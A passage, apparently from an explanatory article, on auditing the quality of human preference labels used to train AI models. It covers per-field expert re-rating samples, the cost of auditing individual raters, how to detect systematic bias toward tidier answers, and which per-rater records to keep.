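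Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger AI model re-rate a random 5% of a dataset. For a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, that means 2,000, which is plenty overall. But if only 400 of the 40,000 concern drug doses, the sample will contain about 20 of those, far too few to judge whether their ratings are reliable. It's better to set a number for each field than a percentage for the whole dataset. An AI model is cheaper than experts, but it might share the raters' preference for confident prose.

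This approach becomes expensive if the company wants to judge each rater individually. Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell a fully careful rater from one who guesses too often. So many are needed because many of the comparisons are close calls, on which careful people disagree anyway. Inspecting 100 labels for each of 200 raters would cost $500,000 at $25 a label. They point out that a company with that budget could hire the experts to do the rating instead. An audit of the field avoids this expense because it pools everyone's labels.

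The same sample can show whether the errors are systematic, which measuring agreement among the generalists cannot do. Suppose the medically better answer is also the tidier one in about half of the 323 medical comparisons. Random errors would be about equally common in both halves. If the generalists are wrong in 15% of the comparisons where the better answer is tidier and 45% of the others, they are favoring tidier answers. That difference is about six times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

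Expert re-rating catches misconceptions that the raters share, because the specialist's knowledge doesn't come from the group. Gold questions can do the same when specialists write them, but they cover only the errors that somebody thought to test. Expert re-rating of a random sample can also catch errors that nobody anticipated. Re-rating won't show why a label is wrong, so the company would still need repeated questions or response times to tell whether a rater lacked knowledge or rushed. It is also of little use if the specialist works outside their own speciality or asks a chatbot without saying so.

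To run these checks, a company has to save each rater's individual label before it merges scores or removes outliers. It also needs a code identifying each rater, which needn't reveal their name, and a record of the rater's qualifications, the time of each rating, the order of the answers and any note. Many public datasets, including HelpSteer2, lack these details. In the cardiology example, an auditor could see that a pharmacist had disagreed only by looking at the separate records.
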